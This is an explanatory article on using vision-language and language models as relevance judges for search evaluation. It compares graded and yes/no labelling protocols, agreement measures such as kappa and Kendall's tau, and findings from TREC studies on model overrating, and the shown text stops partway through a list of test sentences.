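# Vision-language models as judges of retrieval results: graded and yes/no relevance labels and their reliability

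## Relevance labels, rating scales and measures of agreement

A search system takes a query and returns a ranked list of items, such as web pages, product photographs or medical articles with figures. To compare search systems, developers need to know which of the returned items answer the query. For decades, people looked at each item and gave it a label, called a relevance judgment, that records how well the item answers the query. Developers now give much of this work to vision-language models (VLMs), which take both images and text as input. A VLM prompted to produce relevance judgments is called a VLM judge.

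A VLM judge is faster and cheaper than a person, but its labels are only useful if they lead to the same conclusions about search systems as careful human labels would. The tools for checking this come from information retrieval research, and most predate VLMs.

### How a search system is tested

Researchers usually test retrieval systems in the laboratory with a test collection, which consists of a fixed set of documents or images, a fixed set of queries, and relevance judgments that connect the two. The method goes back to the Cranfield experiments of the 1960s. It became a shared routine through the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1992. At TREC, research groups run their systems on the same queries and submit their ranked lists, human assessors label the items, and the organisers score each system using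 the labels and positions of the items it returned.

Nobody can label millions of items for every query, so TREC assessors label a pool, which the organisers make by merging the top items (often the top 100) from each submitted list. *Toward Automatic Relevance Judgment using Vision–Language Models for Image–Text Retrieval Evaluation* (Yang and Lin, 2024) describes a pool made from the top 25 or 30 images in each of 16 system runs. The queries were 74 sections of Wikipedia articles that needed an illustration. NIST's assessors labelled 9,818 pairs of text and image as 0 (non-relevant), 1 (related) or 2 (relevant), about 133 pairs per query. TREC's early text collections averaged 1,464 labels per query. At two labels a minute, 50 such queries would take one person about 75 working days, which largely explains the appeal of an automatic judge.

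Pooling can also put new systems at a disadvantage. Most scores count an item outside the pool as non-relevant, so a new system loses points for good items that none of the pooled systems found. Pires, Nunes and Teixeira (2025), in *Expanding Relevance Judgments for Medical Case-based Retrieval Task with Multimodal LLMs*, work with a medical collection from 2013 in which assessors had labelled about 430 of some 75,000 articles per query. The systems behind that pool all predate the neural search methods that developers now want to test on it. A model could fill such gaps cheaply, but Voorhees, in the NIST lecture slides *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, warns that bias harms a test collection much more than missing labels do, and prefers a small, fair set of judgments to a large one that may favour some systems.

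Several common scores need only yes/no labels. Precision at k is the share of relevant items among the first k results. Recall is the share of all relevant items that the system found. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant item. Average precision combines precision with position:

AP = (1/R) × Σ P(i) × rel(i)

Here R is the number of relevant items for the query, P(i) is the precision at position i, and rel(i) is 1 if the item at position i is relevant and 0 otherwise. Averaging this value over all queries gives mean average precision (MAP), which was TREC's main score for many years.

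### The origin of graded relevance

All of these scores give a system as much credit for a barely acceptable item as for an excellent one. Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2017), in *IR evaluation methods for retrieving highly relevant documents*, a reprint of a 2000 paper, argued for graded labels for this reason. A large database may hold more relevant documents than anybody wants to read, so a good system should put the best ones first, and yes/no labels cannot show whether it does.

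Their own test used 53,893 newspaper articles and 30 requests. Two journalists and two information specialists had judged the articles on four levels: 0 for irrelevant, 1 if the article mentions the topic only in passing, 2 if it discusses the topic briefly, and 3 if the topic is its main theme. The collection held 366 articles at level 3, 700 at level 2 and 857 at level 1. A yes/no scale with a low bar would have put all 1,923 into one class, although fewer than one in five was highly relevant. Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated gain-based indicators of IR performance*, point out that TREC's bar at the time was this low, since a document counted as relevant if it had one sentence pertaining to the request.

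Grades require a score that makes use of them. The two researchers treated each grade as a gain for the user and added up the gains down the list, dividing each by the logarithm of its position because users are less likely to reach items further down. The result is discounted cumulative gain (DCG). For the first k positions, with G(i) as the grade of the item at position i:

DCG(k) = G(1) + Σ G(i) / log₂ i, summed from i = 2 to k

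A query with many excellent items would produce a larger DCG than a query with few, whatever the quality of the system. The 2002 paper therefore divides by the DCG of the best possible order, with all level 3 items first, then level 2, then level 1:

nDCG(k) = DCG(k) / ideal DCG(k)

The paper's example is a list with the grades 3, 2, 3, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 0. Its DCG at position 10 is 9.61. The ideal list begins 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and reaches 11.83, so nDCG is 9.61 / 11.83, or 0.81. If the system swaps the items at positions 6 and 9, a highly relevant item moves up, a marginal one moves down, and nDCG rises to 0.82. With yes/no labels that count every grade above 0 as relevant, the swap doesn't change the score.

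Two properties of nDCG matter when a model supplies the grades. First, the ideal order comes from the same labels as the score, so a query can still score a perfect 1 when every available item is weak. Second, the gain assigned to each grade is a choice. A common later variant uses 2^grade − 1 as the gain and divides it by log(position + 1). Grade 3 then has a gain of 7 and grade 2 a gain of 3, so a judge that mistakes a 2 for a 3 overstates the gain by 4, compared with 1 in the original formula.

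### Asking for a grade and asking for a decision

A developer can put the question to a VLM judge in two ways. In a graded protocol the judge picks one of several ordered levels. An invented prompt for a shop's image search might read:

> The query is "red enamel teapot". Look at the photograph and read the product title. Answer 2 if the product is exactly what the query describes, 1 if it fits only partly (for instance, a red teapot made of china), and 0 if it does not fit. Reply with one digit.

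In a direct binary protocol the judge has only two answers:

> The query is "red enamel teapot". Look at the photograph and read the product title. Does the product match the query? Reply yes or no.

The first prompt has a level for a partial match like the china teapot. The second leaves the model to decide whether a partial match counts as a match, and the answer doesn't show that the case was close.

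An analyst can also derive yes/no labels from grades by applying a threshold, for example by counting 1 and 2 as relevant. The analyst chooses the threshold for these binarised labels after collecting the grades, and can move it and report results for each position. In a direct binary protocol, the threshold is implicit in the model's answers and depends on the wording of the prompt, so changing it requires running the model again. The two methods can produce different labels even for the same model and images.

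Studies often mix graded and yes/no labels. Pires and colleagues ask their model directly whether an article is relevant to a medical case, reasoning that language models are not tuned to give calibrated relevance scores. The human labels in their collection, however, were first given on a three-level scale and later converted to yes/no. The collection's organisers recognised two rules for such conversions, a "lenient" rule that counts partially relevant articles as relevant and a "strict" rule that does not. Yang and Lin instead ask for a number from 1 to 100, which they then convert into three grades.

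The wording of each level also matters. In *Evaluating Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs in Multimodal Search Relevance Judgements*, Terragni, Cuong and colleagues (2024) defined grade 1 for human annotators as a partial match with the query's intent. One of their model prompts defines it as "pretty similar" and adds that the model should be strict and will rarely need this grade. Both scales run from 0 to 2, but grade 1 has a somewhat different meaning in each, so a disagreement between human and model may come from the instructions rather than the model's reading of the picture.

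Both example prompts are pointwise, meaning that the judge assesses one item at a time. In pairwise judging it compares two items and picks the better one, and in listwise judging it assesses more than two together, often by putting them in order. Pairwise judging doesn't require an absolute standard, but the number of comparisons grows quickly, with 4,950 pairs for 100 images. Pairwise and listwise answers also depend on which other items are in the prompt, and sometimes on their order. Researchers can add pointwise labels directly to a test collection and use them to evaluate future systems. Yang and Lin chose pointwise judging, as did Pires and colleagues.

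### Kappa, weighted kappa and tau

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It is misleading when one label dominates. If 95 of 100 images are non-relevant, a judge that answers "no" every time agrees with the human on 95% of them and has told nobody anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept their own label frequencies but assigned the labels at random. pₑ equals the product of the two raters' frequencies for each label, summed over all labels. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, as with the judge that always answers "no", and negative when agreement is below chance.

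Researchers often describe kappa values in words. Terragni and colleagues use the customary bands: slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. These cutoffs are conventions, and no statistical result establishes that 0.61 is good enough for testing a search system or that 0.59 is too low.

Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike, so on a scale of three levels a 0 against a 2 counts no more than a 0 against a 1. Weighted kappa gives distant disagreements a larger weight. The quadratic version, which is the usual one for rating scales, is:

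weighted κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

K is the number of levels, oᵢⱼ is the share of items that the human graded i and the judge graded j, and eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. With three levels, a one-step disagreement has weight 0.25 and a two-step disagreement has weight 1. The formula gives the same value as plain kappa when there are only two levels.

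Both kappas compare labels item by item. People who run a test collection usually care about something else, which is whether two sets of labels put the search systems in the same order. Kendall's tau measures that. One ranks the n systems with each set of labels and looks at every pair of systems:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

In Kendall's tau, C is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and D is the number in opposite order. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Ten systems form 45 pairs, so swapping two neighbours gives (44 − 1)/45, or 0.96, while swapping the first and last systems gives 0.24. Researchers often treat two rankings as practically equivalent when tau reaches 0.9. This threshold needs care because tau tends to be higher when the systems differ widely in quality, and because swapping the two best systems lowers tau as much as swapping the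 two worst.

### A worked example

Suppose that a person and a VLM judge both grade the same 100 image results as 0, 1 or 2. The figures are invented.

| | Judge gives 0 | Judge gives 1 | Judge gives 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human gives 0 | 40 | 18 | 2 | 60 |
| Human gives 1 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 20 |
| Human gives 2 | 1 | 4 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 45 | 34 | 21 | 100 |

The two agree on 40 + 12 + 15 = 67 images. The agreement expected by chance is 0.60 × 0.45 + 0.20 × 0.34 + 0.20 × 0.21 = 0.38, so plain kappa is (0.67 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.47.

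The two labels differ by one step for 30 of the 100 images and by two steps for 3. Weighted kappa gives these disagreements weights of 0.25 and 1, so the weighted disagreement is 0.30 × 0.25 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.105. The weighted disagreement expected by chance is 0.317, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.105/0.317 = 0.67.

The analyst then converts both sets of grades to yes/no labels. If grades 1 and 2 count as relevant, the human and the judge agree on 40 non-relevant and 35 relevant images, and kappa is 0.51. If only grade 2 counts, they agree on 74 non-relevant and 15 relevant images, and kappa is 0.66.

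| Statistic | Observed agreement | Agreement by chance | Kappa | Customary description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain kappa, three grades | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.47 | moderate |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.895 | 0.683 | 0.67 | substantial |
| Kappa, grades 1 and 2 relevant | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.51 | moderate |
| Kappa, only grade 2 relevant | 0.89 | 0.674 | 0.66 | substantial |

The judge and its labels are the same in every row. Most of the difference between rows comes from the 18 images that the person graded 0 and the judge graded 1. Plain kappa counts each of these as a full disagreement, and so does the cut at grade 1, which separates the two grades. Weighted kappa counts each as a quarter of a disagreement. The cut at grade 2 counts them as agreements, because both grades fall on the non-relevant side.

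Which figure to use depends on what the labels are for. Weighted kappa is most useful to a team that computes nDCG from the grades, although its weights are not the gains of nDCG and it ignores where in the ranking the errors fall. A team that wants to know whether a shop shows customers unsuitable products needs the figure for the cut at grade 1, and the judge is worse for that purpose than the 0.66 suggests. The table also shows overrating, which means that the judge tends to give items higher labels than human assessors do. It grades 24 images above the human and 9 below. A report that gives only kappa leaves this out, because kappa does not show the direction of errors.

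The table can't show how the same model would perform under a direct binary protocol. Each of the 34 images it graded 1 could be labeled either yes or no, so if the model stayed consistent with its own grades, it could label anywhere from 21 to 55 images yes.

### Disagreement among human assessors

Human assessors do not agree perfectly with each other, so a kappa of 0.47 should be compared with human agreement as well as with the maximum of 1. In the Tampere newspaper collection, Järvelin and Kekäläinen's assessors gave the same grade in 73% of the cases that more than one of them judged, differed by one level in 21%, and differed by two or three levels in 6%.

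Voorhees (1998) tested whether such disagreement makes test collections unreliable. She used 48 queries from TREC-4, the conference's fourth round. According to NIST's slides, a primary assessor and two secondary assessors judged each query, and 14 people took part. The three opinions on a query are equally legitimate, so picking one assessor per query gives a complete set of labels, and there are 3^48 possible sets. Voorhees ranked the competing systems by mean average precision under different sets and compared the rankings.

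The assessors often disagreed about which documents were relevant. Such disagreement is usually measured by overlap, the number of documents that both assessors call relevant divided by the number that at least one of them calls relevant. The primary assessor's overlap with the two secondary assessors was 0.42 and 0.49. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) re-examines the same data and argues that even these values are too high for the whole pool. The secondary assessors had seen 91% of the documents that the primary assessor found relevant but only 14% of the others (averaged over queries), so they had few chances to find relevant documents that the primary assessor had rejected. The paper estimates overlaps of 0.30 and 0.35 for the whole pool. It also estimates that the primary assessor and the first secondary assessor gave the same label to 91% of the documents,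 mostly because both rejected 87%. Of the 8.2% that the primary assessor accepted, the secondary assessor accepted about half. These averages correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.44.

The ranking of the systems hardly changed. NIST gives a mean Kendall's tau of 0.938 between rankings from different sets of labels, so about 3 in every 100 pairs of systems changed places. Results were similar for other query sets, scores and groups of assessors. The scores themselves changed with the assessor, and Voorhees concludes in her slides that only comparisons between systems are meaningful, not absolute scores.

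That experiment used yes/no labels, long news documents and queries with a written description of what the searcher wanted. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated it under conditions closer to those of a VLM judge with a rating scale. It used 43 short web queries from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track, with brief passages, four relevance grades and no description of the searcher's need. For each query, two of eight retrieval researchers re-judged a large sample of the passages.

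On a four-grade scale, Cohen's kappa between the official labels and the new ones was between 0.11 and 0.19, depending on the group of annotators. It rose to between 0.28 and 0.31 when the grades were reduced to two. Some of this gain would be expected on any scale with fewer levels, but annotators in a pilot also told Parry and colleagues that they could not tell a relevant text from a highly relevant one. Other disagreements arose because annotators interpreted the query differently, without either being mistaken. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one annotator imagined a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect. The other imagined a reader with medical knowledge who needed only the connection between the two conditions, and so rejected nearly every text.

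System order was again stable, with a tau of about 0.90, but systems built on large language models often swapped places with smaller neural systems, and some systems based on GPT-4o fell significantly in rank under the new labels. The same experiment suggests a ceiling for any judge. When Parry and colleagues ranked the passages by the new annotators' grades and scored that ranking with the official labels, it reached an nDCG at position 10 of at most 0.81.

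### How system order survives poor labels

The reason why rankings can hold while labels differ is mostly arithmetic. Take yes/no labels, and suppose that a judge accepts a share t of the items that the human calls relevant and a share f of the items that the human rejects. If a system's true precision is p, the precision that the judge's labels produce is, on average:

measured precision = t × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (t − f) × p

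If t is larger than f and both are the same for every system, a better system gets a better measured score. In the worked example with the cut at grade 1, the judge accepts 35 of the 40 relevant images and 20 of the 60 non-relevant ones, so t is 0.875 and f is 0.33. A system with a true precision of 0.50 then scores 0.60, and one with a true precision of 0.40 scores 0.55. Both scores are too high and the gap has shrunk by almost half, but the order is correct. Averaging over many queries removes much of the random error. Assessors also agree more about the documents near the top of the rankings, which helps because these count most in scores such as nDCG and average precision.

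Random error hides smaller gaps more easily, so an inaccurate judge needs more queries to separate two systems of similar quality. Model judges can show a weaker form of the same pattern, agreeing with human assessors more on the order of systems than on individual labels. In Yang and Lin's test, GPT-4V reached a tau of 0.4 for system order but a kappa of only 0.08 for labels. A tau of 0.4 means that three in ten pairs of systems are in the wrong order, so agreement is far lower than between human assessors.

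The arithmetic no longer holds when the judge's error rates differ between systems. Suppose the weaker system in the example returns images that the judge tends to overrate, so that f for its results is 0.45. Its measured precision is then 0.875 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.62, above the better system's 0.60. Overall kappa would fall only a little. Overrating may be riskier than strictness. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* cites simulations by Carterette and Soboroff in which "conservative" assessors left the ranking of systems stable and "liberal" ones disrupted it.

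Voorhees's result needs to be tested before it is applied to a VLM judge. Her 14 assessors had different biases, which varied from query to query and partly cancelled out, whereas a single model has the same biases on every query in the collection.

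## Text passages at TREC: a four-level scale and its yes/no version

In 2024 TREC used UMBRELA, an open-source tool that grades text passages from 0 to 3, in place of NIST's assessors. This meant relying on a single model with fixed biases. Researchers have since run UMBRELA's prompt on many other models, often converting the grades to yes/no labels before measuring agreement. One team has also asked the same models for a yes or no directly, so these text experiments offer a useful first comparison of graded and binary judging.

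### The UMBRELA prompt

According to *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024), Microsoft researchers disclosed that Bing had used language models for relevance labels since late 2022, alongside expert human labellers. They demonstrated the method with an in-house version of GPT-4 that outsiders could not use. UMBRELA (short for "UMbrela is the Bing RELevance Assessor") reproduces the method with GPT-4o, which OpenAI offered publicly.

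The prompt contains one query, one passage and definitions of the four grades. Grade 0 means the passage has nothing to do with the query. Grade 1 means the passage seems related but doesn't answer the query. Grade 2 means the passage has some answer, which may be unclear or buried in other material. Grade 3 means the passage is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer.

The model should then consider the intent behind the search, measure how well the passage matches that intent (M), measure how trustworthy the passage is (T), and weigh these into a final score (O). Its reply must be a fixed phrase and one whole number, with no reasoning, so a user can't check whether the model followed these steps.

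*Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025) gives an example in which the query asks for the best foods to lower cholesterol. The passage explains two kinds of dietary fibre, lists foods that contain each, and mentions that soluble fibre lowers cholesterol. The human assessor and three of the four models tested gave the passage a 2, and the smallest model gave it a 3.

They ran the prompt on collections from three years of TREC's Deep Learning track, which uses short web queries, and compared the results with the published ones for GPT-4o. For the yes/no kappa in the table, grades 2 and 3 count as relevant, which is TREC's convention for this scale. Tau measures agreement between rankings of systems by nDCG at position 10.

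| Model | Kappa, four grades (2019 / 2020 / 2023) | Kappa after the yes/no cut | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.36 / 0.35 / 0.31 | 0.50 / 0.45 / 0.42 | 0.89 / 0.94 / 0.91 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.36 / 0.36 / 0.26 | 0.52 / 0.43 / 0.37 | 0.90 / 0.94 / 0.93 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 0.27 / 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.45 / 0.34 / 0.39 | 0.87 / 0.91 / 0.95 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.11 / 0.12 / 0.19 | 0.24 / 0.19 / 0.32 | 0.89 / 0.87 / 0.93 |
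| FLAN-T5-large | 0.05 / 0.04 / 0.06 | 0.29 / 0.23 / 0.21 | 0.86 / 0.72 / 0.87 |

Kappa is higher after the cut to yes/no labels in every case. A simple explanation is that 0 and 1 now count as agreement, as do 2 and 3. Farzi and Dietz instead attribute the increase to a greater likelihood of chance agreement, but kappa already subtracts chance agreement.

Tau barely responds to label quality, so a tau in the high 0.80s is weak evidence that a judge labels passages accurately. FLAN-T5-large, a small model with 783 million parameters, reached a four-grade kappa of only 0.06 on the 2023 collection, yet its labels put about 93% of system pairs in the right order. A cruder method does nearly as well in some years. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) ranked each query's passages by a plain text-similarity score and cut the list at the expected share of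 each grade. These labels gave a tau of 0.87 for 2019 and 0.86 for 2020, but only 0.70 for 2021.

Farzi and Dietz also tried a more basic prompt on LLaMA-3-8B, without the steps on intent and trustworthiness. They conclude that small changes of wording make no noticeable difference. The kappa values are consistent with this, but tau for 2019 fell from 0.89 to 0.79 with the basic prompt, a larger drop than from GPT-4o to FLAN-T5-large for the same year.

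### The 2024 comparison with NIST's assessors

The three collections in the table are old enough that their labels may have been in a model's training data. TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) reduced this risk by using 301 new queries, which its organisers collected from Bing's logs shortly before the deadline. In RAG, a system finds passages and a language model writes an answer from them. For the retrieval half, 19 teams submitted 77 runs. The pool combined the top 20 passages from each run and held an average of 360 passages per query.

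Upadhyay and colleagues compared four ways of labelling these pools. In one, UMBRELA graded the passages for all 301 queries by itself. In the other three, NIST's assessors worked on smaller sets of queries, with a different level of help from the model in each. The tau values in the table compare the ranking from UMBRELA's labels with the ranking from the assessors' labels in each condition, on the same queries.

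| Condition | What the assessor saw | Queries | Tau, nDCG@20 | Tau, nDCG@100 | Tau, recall@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully manual | The whole pool, no model grades | 27 | 0.890 | 0.944 | 0.929 |
| Filtering | Only passages that UMBRELA graded 1 or higher, no model grades | 29 | 0.885 | 0.922 | 0.931 |
| Post-editing | The same selection, grouped by UMBRELA's grade | 30 | 0.867 | 0.943 | 0.919 |

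Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that UMBRELA can replace manual labels for comparing whole runs. The first row supports this for systems that differ as much as these 77 did, since a tau of 0.890 means that about one pair in eighteen is in the wrong order. It does not justify trusting the labels for a single query. The average tau for nDCG@20 was 0.553 when computed separately for each query, which means that more than a fifth of the pairs were in the wrong order. Run-level agreement also fell with fewer queries, to an average tau of 0.768 on random thirds of the manual set (nine queries each).

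Their second conclusion is that combining human and model work brought no clear benefit. Ian Soboroff of NIST, a co-author, had earlier argued against fully automatic labels and saw more promise in combining the two. Filtering meant that assessors did not have to judge about 40% of the pool, but the rankings from the two mixed conditions were no closer to the fully manual ranking than UMBRELA's ranking was. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker because each condition covered different queries, so differences between rankings can come from the queries as well as the method.

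Post-editing changed the labels. Per-query tau between UMBRELA and the assessors rose to 0.718 when the assessors knew the model's grades. NIST's *2024 RAG Search Track* (2025), the page that distributes the labels, records for each one whether the assessor had been told "Related", "Highly Relevant" or "Perfectly Relevant". Some of the extra agreement probably comes from anchoring. *NORMASTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case from a Brazilian legal collection, where an expert reviewed a model's labels and agreed with all of them. The collection's creators warned of confirmation bias.

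### Stricter assessors

The average counts per query show where UMBRELA and the assessors parted in the fully manual condition.

| Grade | NIST assessors | UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 172 | 108 |
| 1 | 73 | 115 |
| 2 | 57 | 77 |
| 3 | 27 | 33 |

UMBRELA put 68 more passages per query at grade 1 or above than the assessors did, 26 more at grade 2 or above, and 6 more at grade 3. Counting grade 1 and above as "yes" would therefore keep most of the overrating in the yes/no labels, while counting only grade 2 and above would remove more than half of it. The model and the assessors used the same four grade definitions, so differences in the instructions can't explain the gap.

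At the top of the scale, UMBRELA and the assessors often disagreed by one grade. Both gave a 3 to 263 passages, but UMBRELA also gave a 3 to another 384 that the assessors had graded 2. With filtering and post-editing, Upadhyay and colleagues also had to drop three queries because the assessor rejected every passage that UMBRELA had not filtered out.

Some of these differences arose because the model drew inferences that the assessor did not. For a query about what Marius changed in the Roman Empire, one document consisted of clues that described Marius without naming him. UMBRELA gave it a 3, and the assessor gave it a 0. UMBRELA also accepted a page on recycling batteries and light bulbs for a query about disposing of electronic devices. The assessor was sometimes wrong. For a query about cancer rates "on the east coast", the assessor gave the highest grade to a document about people of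 Eastern European Jewish heritage, which UMBRELA rejected.

Upadhyay and colleagues report counts of this kind but no kappa, and they couldn't afford a second assessor for the same queries. People also differ in strictness, so the study doesn't show how much of the gap is specific to the model.

### Five levels and several judges in 2025

In 2025 the track's organisers replaced short queries with narratives of two or three sentences and split each narrative into simpler parts. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a new scale based largely on how many of these parts a passage covers. A passage gets 0 if it is irrelevant, 1 if it is related but too general, 2 if it covers one part, 3 if it covers two or three, and 4 if it covers four or more.

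The automatic labels came from an ensemble of models, each given an UMBRELA-style prompt: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 Thinking 32B and two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. NIST's *ensemble_umbrela1* (2025), the record of a run the organisers submitted, describes a majority vote over the labels of UMBRELA variants. Unlike the assessors' scale, the prompt tells the model to lower the grade by one or two levels if the passage contains unrelated material. One of the organisers' baselines also used a Qwen3 model to reorder its results, so the circularity objection that Clarke and Dietz have raised against model judges could apply here.

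The organisers call the ensemble a reliable substitute for manual labels at the level of whole runs, based on 22 narratives that NIST's assessors judged. In the published scores, the same ten runs have the highest nDCG@30 under both sets of labels, but the tau within those ten is only 0.51. Six of them score within 0.013 of each other on the manual labels, so some changes in their order are unavoidable. Agichtein and colleagues also found, on older collections, that every automatic method they tested ordered the ten best runs less reliably than the full set.

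Agreement on individual labels was low. In a separate task of the 2025 track, five groups submitted 36 sets of relevance judgments, and the best sets matched the assessors on 30% to 34% of the labels. Two raters picking among the five levels uniformly at random would match on 20%.

### A grade and a decision from the same models

All the yes/no figures so far come from grades that an analyst converted to yes/no labels afterwards. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, also asked models for a yes/no label directly. They used passages from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks and four small open-weight models with three to eight billion parameters. They tested two variants of the UMBRELA prompt, one with four grades and one with only "relevant" and "non-relevant". For the binary variant, they converted the official human grades to yes/no labels, with grades of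 2 or higher counted as relevant.

| Model and year | Kappa, yes/no prompt | Kappa, four grades | Overrated / underrated, yes/no prompt | Overrated / underrated, four grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, 2019 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 38% / 4% | 62% / 8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 2019 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 19% / 11% | 50% / 12% |
| Mistral-7B, 2019 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 22% / 7% | 54% / 10% |
| Qwen-3-8B, 2019 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 21% / 6% | 47% / 10% |
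| Gemma-3-4B, 2020 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 45% / 2% | 67% / 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 2020 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 19% / 6% | 51% / 8% |
| Mistral-7B, 2020 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 22% / 4% | 55% / 7% |
| Qwen-3-8B, 2020 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 23% / 3% | 45% / 7% |

Every model overrated passages far more often than it underrated them, under both prompts. The percentages look less severe for the yes/no prompt, but they are shares of all passages, few of which are relevant. About 15% of the 2020 passages are relevant by the assessors' grades, while Qwen accepted 35% and Gemma 58%. Gemma accepted roughly half of the non-relevant passages, and Qwen a little over a quarter.

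Yu and colleagues suggest that language models may suit coarse yes/no tasks better than fine grading, because the yes/no labels had higher kappa and less overrating. The raw figures aren't enough to establish this, since a four-level scale offers more ways to disagree. The fairer test is to convert the model's grades to yes/no labels with a cutoff of 2 and compare them with its direct yes/no answers. When Yu and colleagues did this, the converted grades showed less overrating than the direct answers. On this measure, a developer who wants yes/no labels does better to ask for grades and convert them. However, the paper doesn't report the size of the improvement or a kappa for the converted grades, and fewer false acceptances could mean more missed answers.

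A likely explanation is that some passages are on topic but don't contain an answer. The assessors gave these passages grade 1, and they made up about 17% of the passages in both years. The graded prompt describes this case and puts it below the cutoff for "relevant". The binary prompt has no such level, and a model that tends to label these passages "relevant" would overrate passages by about as much as Qwen, Mistral and Llama do.

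Agichtein and colleagues found related evidence with a different method, in which Claude Opus 5.5 wrote short Python programs for each query that labelled passages by looking for words and patterns. Programs that returned only yes or no agreed less with NIST than programs that answered four questions about the passage, whose answers a fixed formula turned into a grade. The difference was 0.113 (95% interval 0.059 to 0.170) in Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure read much like kappa. Programs that returned a grade from 0 to 3 did as well as those that answered the four questions. Because these programs match words and don't read passages as a model does, the result mainly shows that the form of the requested output can matter.

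For Llama models, however, direct yes/no answers gave the higher kappa. LLaMA-3-8B reached 0.24 and 0.19 on the 2019 and 2020 collections after Farzi and Dietz converted its grades to yes/no labels, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B reached 0.30 and 0.27 with direct yes/no answers. The two studies used different model versions and somewhat different prompts, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason to test both protocols with the model being used.

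### The middle of the scale

Yu and colleagues tabulated each model's grades against the human assessors' grades. Passages that the assessors had rejected seldom received a 3 but often received a 1 or a 2, and these milder errors make up most of the overrating. A few errors were larger than one level. If all of Qwen's errors on the 2019 passages had been off by one level, its grades would have averaged 0.37 above the assessors', but the actual difference was 0.46.

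Part of the pattern follows from the scale and the distribution of grades in the pool. A passage with a true grade of 0 can only be misgraded upward, and 56% of the 2019 passages and 68% of the 2020 passages have that grade. Any tendency to avoid 0s therefore produces mostly extra 1s and 2s.

The definition of grade 1 adds to this because "seems related", read literally, fits most of the passages in the pool. Search systems ranked those passages highly, so nearly all of them share a subject or some words with the query. NIST's assessors read the definition more narrowly, and Agichtein and colleagues tell their model in the prompt that assessors gave a 0 to many passages that shared only words or a general topic with the query.

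An intermediate grade is also a safe choice for an uncertain model, because a label of 1 is wrong by only one level if the correct grade is 0 or 2. In *TRUE*, Dewan, Liu and Shah (2025) refer to a central tendency bias in labels from language models. Human annotators also have trouble with intermediate grades, and some told Parry and colleagues that they could not separate relevant from highly relevant texts.

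Dewan and colleagues show how the choice of cut affects agreement. In their method, one model writes a rubric for each grade from sample passages, and a LLaMA 3 model applies it. On the 2019 passages, kappa was 0.25 for four grades. It was 0.38 when every grade above 0 counted as relevant, 0.46 with the cut between 1 and 2, and 0.27 when only grade 3 counted. The cut between 1 and 2, which TREC usually uses, was also the best on the 2023 data, at 0.39, and tied with the lowest cut in 2020, at 0.35. In these collections, the hardest distinction was between a good answer and a perfect one.

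Larger models make fewer errors of more than one level, but they are still very often off by one. Agichtein and colleagues ran the UMBRELA prompt on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its grade matched NIST's on 55% of 7,402 passages from 2022, was one level off on 40%, and was further off on 5%. It also severely underrated some passages from other years. Of the passages that NIST had graded 3, 24% of those from 2019 and 17% of those from 2020 received a 0.

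### Confidence, length and shared words

If models assigned lower probabilities to their wrong labels than to their right ones, a developer could send the low-probability labels to a person. Yu and colleagues tested this with the probability each model assigned to the label it chose. With the yes/no prompt, the average was above 95% for every model, whether the label was right or wrong. Results with the graded prompt were similar. On the 2019 passages, Gemma's average was 0.987 when it correctly accepted a passage and 0.989 when it wrongly accepted one. Llama's average was slightly higher for correct acceptances (0.902) than for wrong ones (0.881), but the difference is too small to sort labels by.

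They then checked whether the grades depend on anything besides content. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote sampled passages in the active voice, in the passive voice, as a summary and as a longer version, and the judges graded them again. The active and passive versions affected the grades in nearly the same way. Summaries lowered the grades for all four models. Longer versions raised the grades of passages that had started low but sometimes lowered those of passages that had started high, so the judges did not simply reward length. Gemini also checked whether each rewrite kept the original meaning. It could have missed a summary that lost part of an answer, in which case the lower grade would be correct.

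Another experiment separated meaning from shared words. Yu and colleagues took passages that both the assessors and the model had rejected and put one new sentence at the beginning. For the query "do goldfish grow", the three versions were:

- a sentence that answers the query without using its words, saying that these orange cyprinids get bigger throughout their lives;
- a sentence that contains "goldfish" and "grow" only as an example of grouped words;
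- the query itself.

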